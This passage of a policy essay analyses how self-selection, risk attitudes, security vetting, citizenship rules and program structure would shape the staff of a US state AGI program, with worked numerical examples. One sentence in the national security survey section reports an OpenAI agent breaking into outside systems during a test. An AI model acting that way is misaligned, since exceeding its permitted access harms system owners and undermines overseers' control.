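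Evidence from real workplaces suggests that people's personal attitudes to risk carry over somewhat into their work, but it has other possible explanations. Cain and McKeon (2016), in *CEO Personal Risk-Taking and Corporate Policies*, found that firms were riskier when their chief executives had private pilot licenses, even after allowing for pay that rewards risk. Perhaps people who enjoy flying small planes take more chances with a company, but boards of risky firms may also prefer to hire such people. Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2014), in *Retail Financial Advice*, found that a financial advisor's own portfolio predicted the client's portfolio well. The advisors might have been passing on their taste for risk, or just their opinions about which investments were good.

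*Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?* (Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that addresses part of this problem. Advisors received randomly assigned descriptions of investors, so bold advisors couldn't attract bold clients. The advisors' own risk aversion still influenced their recommendations. One reason may be that people misjudge what others want. *Does good advice come cheap?* (Leuermann and Roth, 2012) found that people use their own attitude to risk as a starting point when they guess someone else's. Staff at a secret program could make the same mistake about the public and would have little chance of being corrected.

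Nearly all of this evidence is about money, and none of the experiments involved a small chance of killing a great many people. *Gambling on others' health*, whose title suggests a closer match, also says it is still unclear whether people keep their own risk preferences when they decide for others. A candidate's personal caution is probably a weak guide to how she would handle modest sums for someone else, and nobody knows whether it is any guide to her tolerance for catastrophic risk.

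### Why a state AGI program might not attract typical civil servants

The studies of public employees may be a poor guide even to how a program's staff would treat their own careers. Buurman and colleagues counted workers in schools, hospitals and nursing homes as public employees, along with those in government offices. Ayaita and Stürmer (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Teaching Profession*, found that German teachers were more risk averse than other civil servants, especially about their careers. An AGI laboratory would resemble a school even less than most government offices do.

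Job security seems to be the main reason that cautious people choose government. Pfeifer (2008) found that Germans' attitudes to career risk and unemployment influenced whether they chose public employment more than their attitudes to risk in general did. Working for the government may have little appeal in itself. Lee's (2022) dissertation, *Risk aversion in the public sector workforce*, describes an experiment in which people chose among hypothetical jobs. Those who disliked risk were no more likely than others to choose the public sector, and people stopped caring about the sector once they had direct information about the job. A cautious researcher who learned that a state program might close in three years would have little reason to consider it safe.

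We can add this to the earlier rule that a candidate joins if M (mission value) exceeds L (pay loss) plus R (restrictions). If she also dislikes uncertain income, she joins when

M > L + R + A(σ²ₛ − σ²ₒ),

where σ²ₛ is the variance of her income if she joins the state program and σ²ₒ is its variance if she takes her outside option. When the program offers the steadier income, the last term is negative and makes cautious people more likely to join. When the program's income is less steady, the same term puts them off.

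Suppose there are 100 security hawks, half with a risk aversion of 1 and half with 3. As in the earlier example, their mission values are spread evenly from 0 to 16, and L + R is 8. A permanent post has a variance 1 unit lower than a company job's, and a temporary post has a variance 1 unit higher.

| | Permanent post | Temporary post |
|---|---|---|
| Mission value a bolder hawk needs | 7 | 9 |
| Mission value a cautious hawk needs | 5 | 11 |
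| Bolder hawks who join | 28 | 22 |
| Cautious hawks who join | 34 | 16 |
| Cautious share of recruits | 55% | 42% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the same government could attract mostly cautious hawks or mostly bold ones, depending on the contract it offered. Both groups would want to beat China. They would differ in how willing they were to risk their careers, but might be equally willing to endanger other people.

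A job in a crash program would probably resemble a temporary post, since the program might end when it succeeded, when it failed or when a new president lost interest. A job at a permanent national laboratory could be closer to a lifetime post. Much of an AI researcher's pay can be in company stock, whose value swings widely, so a lifetime government post might appeal to someone tired of the uncertainty. A program with both permanent and temporary staff could have cautious administrators and daring researchers.

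Researchers in a government AGI program would come mostly from companies, often in the middle of their careers, and the Korean data suggest that such people differ from career civil servants. Chang identified 683 people who had moved from the private sector to the public sector. Their real estate holdings showed no significant sign of the usual public-sector caution, and they put more of their wealth into riskier financial assets. They were not AI researchers, and Chang doesn't say why they moved. Even so, they resemble someone who leaves an AI company for a state program more closely than career civil servants do.

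## How beliefs about AI's dangers decide who joins

A candidate's caution about her own career may be a poor predictor of how much danger she would accept for everyone else, and her beliefs about AI probably matter more. Someone who thinks AGI could easily kill millions of people has a much stronger reason to refuse a job building it than someone who thinks it would be fairly safe. If most candidates decided this way, the result would be selection on optimism: the staff would, on average, think the work less dangerous than the field does, even if nobody at the program asked for their views.

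Safety idealists would join because they thought the work was dangerous. AI companies employ many people like this, but some of the best-known have left after losing trust in the companies' leaders.

### How optimists could fill a program

Suppose researchers' estimates of the chance that AGI will cause a catastrophe roughly follow a bell curve, with a mean of 20 percent and a standard deviation of 8 points. About two-thirds of them would then give a figure between 12 and 28 percent. If only people below some cutoff c join, their average estimate is

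μ − σφ(z)/Φ(z), where z = (c − μ)/σ.

Here μ and σ are the field's mean and standard deviation, φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the field below the cutoff. With a cutoff of 20 percent, half the field joins and φ(z)/Φ(z) is 0.399/0.5, or about 0.8. The staff's average is therefore 13.6 percent, which is 0.8 standard deviations below the field's. With a cutoff of 12 percent, only 16 percent of the field joins, and the staff's average falls to 7.8 percent.

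A sharp cutoff exaggerates the effect, because people also care about pay, location and colleagues. Suppose willingness to join also follows a bell curve and has a correlation of −0.3 with a person's estimate of the danger. If the most willing half of the field joined, their average estimate would be 18.1 percent, barely below the field's. But a core team of a few hundred would be about 1 percent of a field of 40,000, and the most willing 1 percent would have an average estimate of 13.6 percent. Even a weak correlation could matter a great deal in a small program, though it would matter less if the program also chose people for skill.

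The staff could still be right. If the true chance of catastrophe were 8 percent, a program that hired only people who put it below 12 percent would include some of the best judges in the field. But if the field's average estimate were right, the people running the tests would believe AGI was less than half as dangerous as it really was.

### Estimates and limits

Two researchers can agree that the danger is 10 percent and disagree about whether to go ahead. They differ in catastrophic-risk tolerance.

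Suppose the estimates are the same as before and each researcher joins only if her estimate is below her own limit. The limits are unrelated to the estimates and average 10 percent, with a standard deviation of 6 points. About 16 percent of the field joins. The recruits' estimates average 10.2 percent, around half the field's average, and their limits average 15.5 percent, about one and a half times the field's.

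The staff would therefore be more optimistic and more tolerant of danger than other researchers. Better evidence might correct their optimism, but it wouldn't necessarily change how much danger they would accept. If new tests convinced everyone that the danger was 15 percent, just over half the recruits would still find it acceptable, compared with a fifth of the field.

### How this differs from the unilateralist's curse

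*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyzes a related problem, in which any one member of a group can take a step that affects everybody. All the members want what is best for everyone, but each has only a rough estimate of whether the step would do good. If it would do harm, one overoptimistic member is enough to cause that harm. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. In 1859 one landowner, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two for hunting, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

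If each of N laboratories independently has a probability p of mistakenly going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose building AGI is worthwhile only if the danger is below 12 percent, the true danger is 20 percent, and the laboratories' estimates vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 8 points. Each laboratory then has a 16 percent chance of mistakenly going ahead. The chance that at least one does is about 50 percent with four laboratories and 82 percent with ten.

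The unilateralist's curse can cause harm even when a group's average estimate of the risk is accurate, because the most optimistic member decides. No researcher could start a state AGI program alone, so selection on optimism would instead lower the average risk estimate of the people inside. The curse also gets worse as more people are able to act, but this selection effect doesn't depend on the program's size. A program that took only people who put the risk below 12 percent would average about 7.8 percent whether it hired 30 of them or 3,000.

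The two problems need different remedies. If the ten laboratories pooled their estimates, the average would be close to 20 percent, and they would probably all hold back. Pooling the estimates of a program's staff wouldn't help nearly as much, because the people with higher estimates never joined.

Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that each member allow for being the most optimistic. In one version of their model, someone who alone could act should go ahead if her estimate of the benefit is above zero. If four people could act, each should wait until her estimate is one standard deviation above zero. A recruit whose colleagues all agree with her that the work is safe could make a similar allowance, since people who disagreed were less likely to be there.

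The curse can also work in reverse. When any one member can block a step, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can, the most pessimistic member decides whether it happens. For this reason, a researcher who feared AGI might want a job in a state program if the job came with real power to stop a dangerous test.

### Why worried people join

William Saunders spent three years at OpenAI on teams preparing for AI smarter than its makers. In his *Principles for the AGI Race*, he imagines himself as a physicist in the 1940s and thinks he might have joined the Manhattan Project to keep Hitler from having the only atomic bomb. But some of the project's scientists worried that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and he writes that even a 1 in 1,000 chance of that would probably have been too high.

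He could take a job at OpenAI despite such a strict limit because joining a dangerous project doesn't mean accepting its danger. A safety idealist may expect the project to go ahead with or without her. If she puts the danger at p and thinks her work would remove a fraction r of it, she expects joining to reduce the danger by p × r. Someone who puts the danger at 32 percent and hopes to remove a thousandth of it would expect to reduce it by 0.032 percentage points. Someone with the same hopes who puts it at 8 percent would expect to reduce it by only 0.008 points, so the more frightened researcher has four times as much reason to join.

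The result depends on r, which would be close to zero if leaders ignored warnings. Distrust therefore discourages the most worried candidates more than others, as in the earlier example of a thousand candidates.

If everyone who puts the danger above 28 percent joined along with everyone who puts it below 12 percent, the two groups would be the same size and the staff's average would return to 20 percent. But the groups would average 32.2 and 7.8 percent, and nobody on the staff would be within 8 points of the overall average, although two-thirds of the field is. The average would return fully to 20 percent only if the two groups joined at equal rates.

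| Who joins | Recruits per 1,000 researchers | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 20% |
| Everyone below 20% | 500 | 13.6% |
| Everyone below 12% | 159 | 7.8% |
| Everyone below 12% and a quarter of those above 28% | 198 | 12.7% |
| Everyone below 12% and half of those above 28% | 238 | 15.9% |
| Everyone below 12% and everyone above 28% | 317 | 20% |

Worry can attract people to a subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a median estimate of about 50 percent for the chance of existential catastrophe, compared with 5 percent in a survey of AI researchers. The paper attributes part of the gap to who chose to attend. Joining a secret program, though, could mean giving up years rather than an evening.

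A few people who worry about AI's dangers have taken government jobs. A year before Paul Christiano joined the American AI safety institute, he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent. The institute's job, however, was to test models, not build them.

### Whether AI companies attract optimists

Several AI companies are already trying to build AGI, so their staff offer the closest thing to a test. If optimists were more likely than worried people to join these companies, the staff should be less worried about AI's dangers than university researchers are.

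The most direct comparison shows almost no difference between researchers in academia and in industry. In the 2023 survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), both groups gave a median of 5 percent for the risk of human extinction. People who had thought more about the subject gave a median of 9 percent. However, most of the industry doesn't build the most advanced models, and researchers at the few companies that do could have answered differently from the industry as a whole.

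Interviews that included staff at those companies suggest that they may be more worried than academics. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers about AI that could take over AI research. Twenty considered this one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and the least concerned were mostly academics. Some interviewees at the companies said that "deep believers" often leave academia to join them. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the sample wasn't random, so the interviews are more useful for suggesting explanations than for measuring the gap.

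People who join an AGI company generally have to believe that AGI is possible, and that belief can raise their estimate of the overall danger. But consider two researchers who both put the overall chance of catastrophe at 10 percent. One thinks there is a 20 percent chance that anyone will build AGI soon and a 50 percent chance that it would be catastrophic. The other thinks there is an 80 percent chance of AGI and a 12.5 percent chance that it would be catastrophic. The first would think an AGI program was probably a waste of time, and would be terrified if it succeeded. The second would be much more likely to join. If the program hired only the second, it would have selected the one who thought AGI was far safer, but a survey of overall risk estimates would show no difference between them.

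Experience at the companies could also produce the pattern. One former employee told Field and colleagues that people inside had repeatedly seen arguments that progress would be slower turn out to be wrong. Academics described a culture of skepticism in which talking about an intelligence explosion could make someone look like a crackpot. So some people may have become worried, or felt free to admit it, only after they joined.

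Trust in companies differs more clearly by employer. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,013 AI experts in the United States for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. Sixty percent of those at universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at private companies. People may avoid employers they distrust, or come to trust the ones they have. Government employees would be the most relevant group for a state program, but too few responded for the survey to report their views separately.

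Many people at the leading companies are worried enough to say so publicly. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported in July that employees, including senior executives, had signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list of signatories from the day the statement appeared, has 1,134 entries. About a quarter of them (267) are anonymous, compared with about half of the early signers of the February letter about military use. Employees may feel safer expressing worry about the pace of AI than opposing a customer as powerful as the Pentagon. The statement doesn't show what share of staff is worried, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that only optimists work at companies trying to build AGI.

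Few AI researchers seem to worry most about extinction. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 of them what worried them most about AI, and only 3 percent named existential risks. Someone could think extinction fairly likely and still name a more immediate problem, so 3 percent may understate the share of safety idealists. Even a group that small could be prominent in a state program. If its members accepted offers at ten times the rate of everyone else, they would make up about 24 percent of the staff. But if they accepted at a tenth of the rate, they would make up 0.3 percent, or about one person in a team of 300.

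A program that lost these people might also lose much of its knowledge of safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Perhaps learning about the dangers makes people worry, or perhaps only worried people learn about them. In either case, a program that recruited mostly unworried people would probably have fewer people who knew what to test for.

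Evidence from the AI companies suggests that people worried about AI can offset the tendency for optimists to join, at least where the worried can work on safety teams and speak publicly. A secret government program would give them less freedom to speak and fewer ways to check whether anyone was acting on their warnings. The tendency for optimists to join would therefore probably be stronger there than at the companies, though nobody has measured it in either place.

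### Why safety researchers leave

Saunders's account of leaving OpenAI is mostly about its leaders. The first draft of the company's rules for dangerous models didn't rule out releasing a model in the highest risk category, which covered systems that could endanger humanity as a whole. Saunders and several colleagues objected, and OpenAI committed not to release models in the top two categories unless it could first reduce the risk. But the chief executive could still overrule the safety advisers, and Saunders felt leaders ignored his other proposals. The board's failed attempt to remove the chief executive in November 2023 further damaged his trust, and he eventually resigned. He lost his remaining trust when he learned that criticizing the company could cost departing employees millions of dollars in equity.

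Other safety researchers gave similar reasons. Jan Leike, who had led Saunders's safety team, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had come second to new products. He soon joined Anthropic, which also builds advanced AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI that spring because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly as it approached AGI. Alex Turner also tried to change Google DeepMind's policy from inside before he resigned.

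These researchers had been willing to work at a company whose technology they considered dangerous. In the rule above, the fall in r seems to have mattered more than any rise in p, because they stopped believing they could make enough difference. A few public accounts can't show how typical this is. People who leave for better pay rarely publish their reasons, and satisfied safety researchers have little reason to write about staying.

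Departures like these could make a divided staff mostly optimistic. A program might start with half its staff putting the risk below 12 percent and half putting it above 28 percent, for an average estimate of 20 percent. If it lost 10 percent of the optimists and 25 percent of the worried staff each year, as in the earlier example, the average would fall to 16.7 percent in three years. Some of the remaining staff might take the falling average as a sign that the work was getting safer.

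Researchers who refuse to work on AGI are harder to study than those who quit, because people who never apply to an AI company don't write resignation letters, and surveys of academics don't usually ask whether they turned a company down. The academics interviewed by Field and colleagues were often skeptical that an intelligence explosion would happen, so many may stay away for reasons unrelated to fear. We don't know how many researchers have refused to work on AGI because they thought it too dangerous, and we would need that number most to estimate how strongly AGI work selects for optimists.

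### What national security professionals think

A survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, suggests that many people with careers in national security see the danger in AI and are uncomfortable with it, contrary to the common image of a security hawk. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) covers 111 practitioners and experts questioned between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Of these, 87 percent had worked for the US government or still did, including retired generals and former senior officials from the White House and several departments.

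Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. They also gave the highest chance of catastrophe that society should accept for the benefits of leading the world in AI. Of the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions, 25 put the danger in a higher range than their limit, 9 put both in the same range, and 22 put the danger lower. The 34 people who put the danger at or above their own limit were 61 percent of those 56, but 31 percent of the whole sample.

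Most respondents did not expect a catastrophe. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), 40 percent thought there was at least a 5 percent chance of one. Many thought the risk was higher than they would accept, because their limits were so strict. The largest group, 35 percent, would accept only a chance below 1 percent, while 12 percent would accept 20 percent or more, and 24 percent were too uncertain to name a limit. A government that recruited from this community could therefore get people with very different tolerances for risk, even if they had similar résumés and agreed about the threat from China.

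Their other answers were also fairly cautious. Between speed and safety, 32 percent favored safety, 29 percent favored speed and 38 percent wanted an even balance. Only 2 percent strongly favored speed. Just 10 percent wanted to prioritize AI that was both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which is roughly what a state AGI program would try to build.

The sample may be more worried than national security professionals in general. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited through professional networks and referrals, which they acknowledge may have favored people who already saw AI as an important policy issue. The survey's funder, the Future of Life Institute, was behind a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. However, national security professionals are hard to survey at all, as a member of the team says in Mauro (2026),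 *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*. The survey also closed just before an OpenAI agent broke into outside systems during a test, and respondents might have been more worried if they had answered after that.

Nobody asked the respondents whether they would join a state AGI program, and many would be more likely to oversee one than to train its models. Those most tolerant of AI's risks might be the most eager to take part. In its January 2026 AI strategy, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote, the Pentagon wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." (Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend.) If a program recruited with that message, people who disagreed would have good reason to stay away, and its staff could be much less cautious than the community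 they came from.

Even a hawk who would tolerate little risk might join if she thought a rival would build AGI anyway. Suppose she would accept at most a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, but puts the danger at 10 percent if the United States builds AGI first and 20 percent if China does. Both risks exceed her limit, but she would join to avoid the larger one. Her colleagues might think her reckless, but her reasoning is close to that of a safety idealist, who also joins because she thinks the danger is high and hopes to reduce it.

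The hawk's argument holds only if the race doesn't make both outcomes worse. Saunders also fears an authoritarian state with dangerous AI, but he fears more that both sides will cut corners to stay ahead. If an American program raised the danger to 25 percent no matter who won, the hawk would have helped create a greater danger than the one she joined to prevent.

A worried hawk and a tolerant one might act the same while the race with China was close. If China fell far behind or agreed to stop, the worried hawk would have a strong reason to slow down, but the tolerant one might want to press on for the benefits. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, faced a similar change during the Second World War. Bostrom and colleagues recount that he helped start Britain's atomic bomb project because he feared Germany would build a bomb first. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding he had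 overestimated the German threat.

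## How vetting and the program's form change who ends up inside

Before admitting researchers to a state AGI program, the government would investigate their backgrounds, probably require American citizenship, and perhaps consider their politics. Self-selection would already have narrowed the pool, and screening could narrow it further in ways nobody intended. The effect of screening would also depend on whether the program was a new laboratory, a state-owned company, or a set of company teams under state direction.

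### From application to clearance

A security clearance is a government decision that someone may see classified information. A candidate with a sponsoring employer fills in a long form about her past addresses, foreign relatives, debts, arrests and drug use. Investigators then check her criminal and financial records. They might also interview her friends and family or give her a polygraph test, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* Officials called adjudicators decide whether anything in the file makes her a security risk. If she passes, the checks continue for as long as she holds the clearance.

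The government rejects people mainly at the adjudication stage, but candidates can drop out at any point, including before they apply. A researcher may assume she would fail because her parents live in Shanghai, or because last year she used marijuana, which is legal in California but not under federal law. Others would pass easily but don't want investigators questioning their friends. Vetting may deter more people than the government rejects, but agencies can't count those who never apply.

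The process is also slow. The latest figures for contractors' employees, from the news site ClearanceJobs, are as follows.

| Stage | Secret | Top secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Decision | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

Both totals have risen since the first quarter of fiscal 2026, when they were 156 and 227 days, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026). Those earlier figures cover only the fastest 90 percent of cases. In a team of 300, the slowest tenth would be 30 people, probably including many who had lived abroad or had foreign relatives, because investigators have more to check in such cases.

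A long wait for clearance favors people with weaker job prospects elsewhere. Suppose a program makes offers to 100 researchers with weak outside options and 100 with strong ones. Each month, 5 percent of those still waiting in the first group and 15 percent in the second take another job. After eight months, about as long as a top secret clearance takes, 66 of the first group and 27 of the second remain, so people with weak outside options make up 71 percent of the recruits. The program could keep more of the researchers with strong options by paying them to do unclassified work while they wait.

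Official figures can make the wait for a clearance look much shorter than it is. The Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* announced the fastest investigations in over a decade, at 57 days for top secret cases by the end of March 2026. That figure covers only the investigation, and only the fastest 90 percent of cases. Jones reports in *DCSA Processing Times* that top secret cases across the government took 205 days from start to finish in the last quarter of 2025. (The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, or DCSA, carries out most background investigations.) Jones also found that the council had changed its figure for secret clearances in that quarter from 104 days to 92 without mentioning the revision.

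Even the agencies may not know how long vetting takes. A review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that 86 percent of their data on vetting times was inaccurate, according to *What DCSA Actually Does*, a guide for employers. GAO also found that nobody measures some of the time at the start of the process. The guide also reports that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) sent back 3.4 percent of application packages in early 2026, which delayed each returned package by an average of 12.5 days. DCSA has more than halved its backlog of cases since 2024, so delays could come down.

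Vetting might also work against people who have spoken out. Adjudicators consider how a candidate has handled confidential information, and someone who warned outsiders about a danger may have broken a confidentiality agreement to do it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) recounts that OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, allegedly for leaking sensitive information, after he wrote an internal memo criticizing the company's security. Aschenbrenner is one of the best-known advocates of a government project, but he might have to explain the firing before he could work on one. The same problem could keep out safety idealists who have broken a rule to report a danger.

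Those who passed vetting would still be closely monitored at work. Anne Neuberger, who was chief risk officer at the National Security Agency after Edward Snowden leaked its secrets, told AI Frontiers that the agency monitored its own staff extensively for unusual activity. It also began requiring two people to approve high-risk tasks. A safety idealist might welcome the two-person rule, because it would make it harder for a reckless colleague to act alone, but still not want to work under constant surveillance.

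The strictest rules might apply to few people. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study of how to protect AI models, told AI Frontiers that most work at the labs doesn't require direct access to the most advanced model's weights. A program could keep those weights in a sealed facility and let most of its researchers work outside. It could then employ a fairly broad mix of people overall, while the small group inside remained much less varied. If the most dangerous tests took place there, that group's views would matter most.

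### What a citizenship rule would do

In general, only American citizens can hold a security clearance. The government can give a noncitizen with rare and urgently needed skills limited access to classified information, but not to top secret material.

Such a rule would exclude a large part of the field. The think tank MacroPolo used papers accepted at a major 2022 conference to track where leading AI researchers had earned their first degrees. Among those working at American institutions, 38 percent had earned them in China and 37 percent in the United States, so by this measure nearly two-thirds had come from abroad. AI Frontiers reports that nearly 50 percent are from China, but its figure covers leading researchers worldwide. Harris and Harris write that "a large fraction" of frontier researchers in American labs are Chinese nationals, but they give no number.

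The country where a researcher took their first degree doesn't establish their citizenship. Many who came to the United States for graduate school have since become citizens, and some who took their first degrees there never have. The MacroPolo figures are also four years old. There doesn't seem to be a public count of U.S. citizens at the leading labs, which is the figure a recruiter would need.

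The citizenship rule could change the staff's views as well as their number. If half the field were noncitizens, and 10 percent of noncitizens were security hawks compared with 30 percent of citizens, hawks would be 20 percent of the field but 30 percent of those eligible. If the two percentages were reversed, hawks would be 10 percent of those eligible. If both groups had the same views, the rule would halve the pool without changing its mix of views.

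Nobody seems to have measured which of these is closest to the truth. CSET's survey included at most about 30 people who said they weren't American citizens, too few to show anything but a very large difference. It is also hard to guess, because a researcher who left China might fear its government more than most Americans do, or might refuse to join a race against the country where her parents live. A French or Indian researcher might not want to help the United States get ahead of anyone, but might be just as worried about safety.

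Requiring citizenship wouldn't satisfy everyone. Harris and Harris warn that the Chinese Communist Party uses people with family or financial ties to China as intelligence sources, including American citizens. If adjudicators took a strict view of such ties, they would also turn away many naturalized citizens. AI Frontiers suggests that background checks might be impossible to complete for a large fraction of the people a program would want. The government would then have to decide whether a smaller risk of spying was worth the loss of their skills. Its choice would also change the mix of views among its staff, and it would have no data on how.

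### The question about the president's orders

Clearance rules aim to keep out people who might betray secrets. In 2025 the federal government began asking ordinary job applicants a more political question. On May 29, the White House's Domestic Policy Council and OPM, the federal personnel office, issued a Merit Hiring Plan that added four essay questions to applications for most federal jobs. In one, applicants were asked how they would "help advance the President's Executive Orders and policy priorities in this role." They were told to name one or two orders or initiatives that were significant to them and explain how they would help carry them out.

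The government's stated aim was to restore merit to hiring. According to OPM's *Merit Hiring Plan Resources*, the plan reaffirms that federal employment is based on "skill, dedication, and a commitment to American ideals." Critics called one of the plan's essay questions a loyalty test. Within a month, OPM issued further guidance stating that the questions were not an "ideological litmus test" and that agencies would not screen out people who left them blank. Bloomberg Law's *Federal Hiring Office Walks Back Essay Questions for New Hires* described the guidance as a rare reversal. According to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Unions Sue Over 'Loyalty Question' in Trump Hiring*, OPM's director, Scott Kupor, maintained that the essays were strictly optional and that hiring decisions could not take political beliefs into account.

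Three unions sued in November 2025. They argued that the question violated the First Amendment and that political appointees could read the answers, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Federation of Government Employees, AFL-CIO v. Kupor*. In April 2026 they told the court that applicants could not skip the question on the government's job site. An OPM official replied that the question was optional by default and that some agencies had changed the setting against OPM's advice.

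By June the essay questions had appeared in about 48,000 job postings. They were in about half of the postings for information technology jobs and nearly three-quarters of those from the Energy Department, according to FedManager's *Federal Unions Escalate Challenge Over OPM Hiring Essays*. The Energy Department oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories and would be an obvious home for a state AGI program. But contractors run those laboratories and employ most of their scientists, who don't apply through the federal job site. A program run the same way might never have used the questions.

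On September 11, 2026, Judge George O'Toole ordered agencies to stop asking job applicants OPM's "loyalty question" while the case continued. He found that the unions would probably succeed in showing that the government had no legitimate interest in applicants' political beliefs (Bracken (2026), *Court blocks OPM 'loyalty question' from use in agency job applications*). But he concluded that he could not stop agencies from considering answers they already had (Wagner (2026), *Judge halts 'favorite EO' question on federal job applications*). Two weeks later, OPM had a new essay question that was less about applicants' politics and more about their ability to follow instructions (Wagner (2026), *Following court order, OPM replaces "favorite EO" question for jobseekers*).

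A question like the first one can affect who applies even if nobody reads the answers. Several federal workers gave sworn statements that the question discouraged them from speaking freely, and the judge relied on such statements in his ruling. A security hawk could probably have sincerely named an order on American leadership in AI. A safety idealist would have had fewer orders to choose from. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier AI, an order that made companies share their safety test results, had recently been overturned. People with few other good job prospects might have written whatever they thought would get them hired.

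There is no public estimate of how many people stayed away. Because only about half of the information technology postings included the essays, an analyst could compare the number and quality of applicants for similar jobs with and without them. But agencies used the essays more often for jobs the administration wanted to fill quickly, so the two sets of jobs may have differed in other ways. Comparing applications before and after the September order would avoid part of that problem.

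### Joining a new laboratory or staying at an old one

A new laboratory selects for people who decide to join, so those who are undecided stay out. When the government takes over an existing company, undecided employees stay by default, and selection depends on who decides to leave.

The earlier acceptance rule, in which mission value (M) must exceed pay loss (L) plus restrictions (R), covers the new laboratory. After a takeover a researcher also has to consider what leaving would cost her, S, so she stays if

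M > L + R − S.

If the 1,000 researchers in the earlier pool all worked for one company, 175 would join a new government laboratory that made them the original offer. If the government instead took over the company on the same terms, and each researcher would lose 6 units by leaving, about 713 would stay.

| | Company before takeover | New laboratory | Takeover, leaving costs 6 | Takeover, leaving costs 3 |
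|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security hawks | 10% | 29% | 12% | 18% |
| Patriots | 25% | 29% | 28% | 33% |
| Safety idealists | 15% | 29% | 18% | 23% |
| Career-minded, strong options | 40% | 0% | 28% | 0% |
| Weak outside options | 10% | 14% | 14% | 26% |
| Number of people | 1,000 | 175 | 713 | 381 |

The staff who remain after a takeover resemble the original company's staff much more than the new laboratory's recruits do, but only while leaving is hard. If the difficulty of leaving fell to 3, half of those who had stayed would go, including all the career-minded. If it fell to zero, the only people left would be the same 175 who would have joined the new laboratory.

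Much of what employees would lose by leaving is unvested equity, meaning shares they receive only if they stay until a certain date. A government that bought out the company could pay for those shares at once or keep to the original schedule. Paying at once would give many researchers enough money to leave and remove a main reason to stay. Keeping to the schedule would keep them for a while, but low turnover in the first year would then be weak evidence of how many wanted to be there.

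Loyalty to colleagues could keep people in place while their team was intact and draw them out if the team left together. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. The crisis also endangered a planned sale of employee shares, so it is unclear how much of the response was due to loyalty. Still, the episode shows that a large AI company can come close to losing nearly all its staff in a few days. If a government took over a company but drove out its leaders, most of the staff might leave too.

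A takeover would retain many more of the people who distrusted the government than a new laboratory would attract. In the earlier example, only 12 or 13 of the 150 safety idealists joined a new laboratory they distrusted. With a leaving cost of 6, about 88 would stay after a takeover. They would know the company's models well and might notice dangers that new recruits would miss. But some would stay only until their shares vested.

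The government could also keep people in the program by limiting their alternatives. If it controlled so much computing power that no private company could train an advanced model, researchers who wanted to do that work would have nowhere else in the country to do it. More of them would stay, though more would also resent it. Vetting would force some people out, because a takeover would require security clearances of people who had never expected to need one. Those who failed would have to leave or move to unclassified work, however much they supported the program.

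When company teams work under state direction, a researcher can usually keep her employer, salary and shares. The program's makeup then depends on who transfers to the government project. People with mild objections can ask for other work, so the project might have fewer doubters than a company the government had taken over. Managers might also choose to send people who already have clearances, or keep their best researchers on the company's own products.

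Transfers are easier to reverse than resignations. Someone who transferred to a government project and disliked it could go back to her old team without giving up her career. That might make people more willing to try it, including some who would never apply to a state laboratory. But it would also let them leave without telling anyone why, and the project could lose its critics one by one while its leaders attributed the departures to normal turnover.

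The clear advantage of entry selection for the government is that nearly everyone has chosen to be there. But the program starts with a smaller and less typical group, and it would struggle to recruit for a remote site. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would sooner join a startup than move to rural North Dakota. Whether a takeover or a new laboratory had the more cautious staff would depend partly on the company taken over. A company with many worried researchers could bring in more safety idealists than a new laboratory would ever attract, while one that had already lost its safety team could bring in almost none.

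### Terms that could broaden the mix

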